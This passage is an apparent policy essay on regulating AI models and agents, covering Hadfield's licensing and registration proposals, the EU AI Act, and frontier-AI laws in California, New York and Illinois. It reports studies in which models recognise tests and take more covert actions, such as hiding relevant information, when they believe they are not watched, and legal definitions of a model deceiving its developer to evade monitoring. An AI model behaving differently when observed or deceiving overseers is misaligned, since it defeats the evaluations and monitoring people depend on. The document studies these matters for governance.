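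A reasonable way to divide the work would be to examine the model for dangers in its weights, such as detailed knowledge of weapons, and each deployer for the dangers its own instructions and tools add. This would avoid most of the repetition but would miss faults that appear only when a particular model is used with a particular tool.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Hadfield and Koh wrote in 2025 that, at least for the foreseeable future, AI agents could not distinguish the laboratory from the real world. Joe Needham and colleagues tested this the same year in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, giving models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for human judges. Researchers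 from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that believing they were in a test led models to take fewer covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, while not believing it led them to take more.

More tests do not solve this problem. If a model behaves well only because it is being tested, the 30 million clean results in the last row of the table would be as uninformative as 300. People also behave better in front of an examiner, which is one reason medical boards accept complaints for as long as a doctor practises. An examiner of AI models needs an equivalent, such as records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

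### An occupational licence for agents

Hadfield and Koh suggest that markets may need a digital version of occupational licensing. Agents would need specialised training before working in law, finance or the management of critical infrastructure. Governments might also restrict agents to approved platforms that allow monitoring. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether public or private bodies should issue the licences, how the rules should change as agents improve, and whether some agents are too dangerous to license.

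This version resembles the requirement that a doctor attend medical school, and modest training requirements for midwives saved lives. But midwives retained skills such as handwashing from year to year, while a deployer can replace an agent's model overnight. An agent's licence would have to lapse when its set-up changed. Otherwise it could outlast the set-up it was granted for, as an ERC-8004 rating can.

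China has come closer to giving AI models an actual exam. According to Hadfield, its 2024 draft security standard for licensing models would require a model to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard bank "correctly". A fixed bank is easy to use and treats every developer alike, but developers can train a model on the questions, and a model's score depends on which questions officials chose.

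### Registering models and licensing their examiners

Hadfield's own proposals start from the problem that governments know too little to write a good examination for AI models. The companies that build the newest models hold most of the knowledge about them. A researcher can buy a car and crash-test it, but cannot rebuild a leading model, because training one costs tens of millions of dollars or more.

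In July 2023 Hadfield, the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar and the publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of the most advanced models. To sell a model in the country, a developer would have to disclose the model's size, how much computing and data it used, where the data came from, what tests the developer had run, and what the developer knew about its abilities and risks. The developer would not have to pass any test and would face penalties only for false or incomplete disclosure. Only the government would see the file.

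They suggested starting just above the size of GPT-4, the largest model available at the time. Hadfield stresses that this threshold is based on what the government doesn't know about larger models, and isn't meant to show where models become dangerous.

The register would let the government control models through their buyers. As with Hadfield's register of agents, a business that bought a model or its services would have to check the registration, and would pay a penalty if it did not. If one developer discovered and disclosed that its model could help design a pathogen, the government could suspend similar models whose developers had not yet looked for the ability, and lawful sales of those models would stop at once. For this to work quickly, a buyer's software might have to check the registration every time it called the model. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a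 model and runs it only on its own computers should have to check too.

Her second proposal, which she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would create a market in private regulators. It has three steps:

1. The government decides what result it wants, for example that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools already do.
2. It licenses several competing private firms to turn that result into detailed rules and tests.
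3. Every AI developer has to choose one of these firms and stay in good standing with it.

The closest existing example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that makes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. It has no competitors, though. Hadfield considers competition essential because most methods for testing AI models do not exist yet, and someone has to invest in developing them.

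Clark's company would be one of the customers, and developers would have a reason to pick the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that any regulator failing to deliver the results the government requires would lose its licence and all its customers, and that its competitors would be glad to report it. She claims only that private regulators are probably no more at risk of capture, meaning control by the companies they regulate, than public ones.

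Whether that reply works depends on how likely the government is to detect leniency. Suppose leniency brings a regulator an extra $5 million a year in fees, its licence is worth $60 million, and the government has a 5 per cent chance each year of noticing. The expected loss is $3 million a year, so the regulator profits from being lenient. Detection is easy when the government can count results, such as accidents per mile driven by autonomous cars. It is hard for biological weapons, because a strict regulator and a lax one would both report no attacks for years. Hadfield accepts that the scheme depends entirely on how well the government can oversee the regulators.

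### The law in Europe

Lawmakers have so far adopted parts of these ideas, mostly disclosure. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and to give businesses that build on a model the information they need. Stricter duties apply to models that could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is in this group. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents, including any that causes a death. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model.

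A second set of rules comes closer to a licence. Before selling an AI system for a "high-risk" use, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider usually does this check itself, and a substantial modification requires a new one. Hadfield observes that the Act leaves much of the detail to private standard-setting bodies that industry dominates. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

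### Incident reports in California and New York

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes these laws as versions of a single template. They cover "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and put most duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. The reports are therefore organised by model version, but the developer's own framework sets out how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

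California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or steals or alters them, and this causes death or injury.
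- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring it out.

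These thresholds are so high that if a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under the first heading until someone was hurt. The definition could also leave out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Unless the attack injured someone or did damage on the scale of $1 billion, only the fourth heading could cover it, and OpenAI would have had to conclude that its agents had deceived it and that catastrophe had become materially more likely. Hospitals could similarly keep a surgeon out of the National Practitioner Data Bank by restricting him for 30 days or less.

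The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its amended form, uses the same four headings but allows only 72 hours for reporting. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. From 1 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, large developers must have a current disclosure statement to build, release or run a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and must be renewed every two years. The office publishes a list of developers that have filed and can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement.

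This is a limited form of the registration Hadfield proposed. It covers the company, not each model, and buyers have no duty to check it. The statement has nothing to do with how safe a model is. A developer with $500 million in revenue that ignored the rule for a year would owe $365,000, or 0.07 per cent of its revenue.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies New York's 72-hour limit and disclosure statement. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which large developers must commission from 2028. An earlier draft of California's bill also included audits, but only from 2030, to give the small industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final text dropped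 them.

An Illinois auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents but may have to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

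In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley sees a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work as intended. This is an improvement, because the published reports in the other two states rest on the developer's word. But the auditor need not test any model and checks the company against a framework the company wrote, so a developer that promises little and keeps its promises will pass. A developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise writing a vague one.

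| Law | Who reports | On what | Who can read it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | developer | each model, and serious incidents | mainly officials | fine of up to 3% of turnover, or withdrawal of the model |
| EU, high-risk uses (postponed) | provider of the system | each system | officials, with a largely public register | fine, or withdrawal from the market |
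| California | developer | each new model, and incidents | the public for model reports, officials for incidents | up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | developer | the same, plus the company's owners and contacts | the same, plus a public list of filers | up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | developer, and an auditor from 2028 | the same, plus the company's compliance | the same, plus a redacted audit report | as in New York |

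In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a person harmed by a model must rely on other law. None of the three provides for suspending a model.

The laws may not last in this form. The law firm Skadden notes in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws regulating AI developers, and California's act gives way to any federal law that overrides it. Illinois would let developers follow a designated federal rule instead, provided the rule also required independent audits.

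### Incident files and criminal records

The state files lack much of what made criminal records useful. Police learn about crimes from victims and witnesses, but an AI incident file depends mainly on reports from the company they would harm. Members of the public may also report incidents, but a customer who has lost money to an AI agent usually doesn't know which model it ran on, and the model leaves nothing like a fingerprint. Employees who deal with safety incidents are probably the best check on the company, and the California and Illinois laws protect them if they come forward.

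AI incident files may also lack outcomes, as arrest records often do. The first report needs only a date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies as an incident. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, but nobody has to record whether it found the cause or fixed the model.

Outsiders cannot fill these gaps because all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's stated reason is that reports may contain information that could threaten public safety, and confidentiality may also make companies more candid. Each state will publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A hospital choosing between two developers could not learn from it which had reported ten incidents and which had reported none. The government's files will name the developers,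 but the public cannot read them, so neither the files nor the summaries can support a reputation.

The best-known public database of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project whose editors collect cases mostly from news reports. Each entry names the companies that allegedly built and used the system and the people it allegedly harmed, and anyone can read it. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. That rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists.

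An incident database built from news reports will cover only a small share of failures. If a model failed seriously once in a million tasks and did ten million tasks a day, it would have ten serious failures a day, or 3,650 a year. Journalists mostly hear about the strange cases and those that reach a court. Entries often name a product but not the model version behind it, and they may never be updated after the news coverage stops. They also don't show how often people used each system without trouble, so the most popular products will tend to look the worst.

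Borrowers and people with criminal records can dispute a wrong entry, at least in principle. An AI company accused in a newspaper needs that right less, because it has plenty of lawyers and publicity staff. Other deployers lose more when nobody records the model version, instructions and tools together, because they could have used that record to avoid a fault.

### Who can afford an examiner

The standard objection to these measures is that they protect large companies from small ones. The $2 million examination that cost a twentieth of a cent per task for a model doing ten million tasks a day would cost a start-up doing 1,000 a day about $5.50 per task. Licensing a model once for all its copies is therefore cheap per task only for companies that run many copies. According to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the state's audit bill, much as doctors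 had campaigned for licences.

Support from the companies under regulation does not show that a law is bad, as the history of midwives' licences made clear. The state laws also exempt small developers from most duties, which directly addresses the objection. If an audit cost $2 million, that would be 0.4 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company required to commission one. Small developers of frontier models still have to publish basic facts about those models and report critical incidents, which costs little. Hadfield likewise expects that disclosure to her register would not burden large or small developers much, because a careful company already keeps the information.

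The exemption also has a drawback, because a small company that learns to train a dangerous model with fewer operations would fall outside all three laws. California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. It sensibly asked a state agency to review the definitions every year.

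The objection is therefore weak against the present state laws but much stronger against an occupational licence for agents. Most agents in law or finance will come from businesses, many of them small, that rent someone else's model. Private regulators could reduce the cost by examining the underlying model once and charging each business only for testing what it had added. Exempting small businesses would cost even less, but their agents have had the least ordinary use, so customers have the shortest records by which to judge them.
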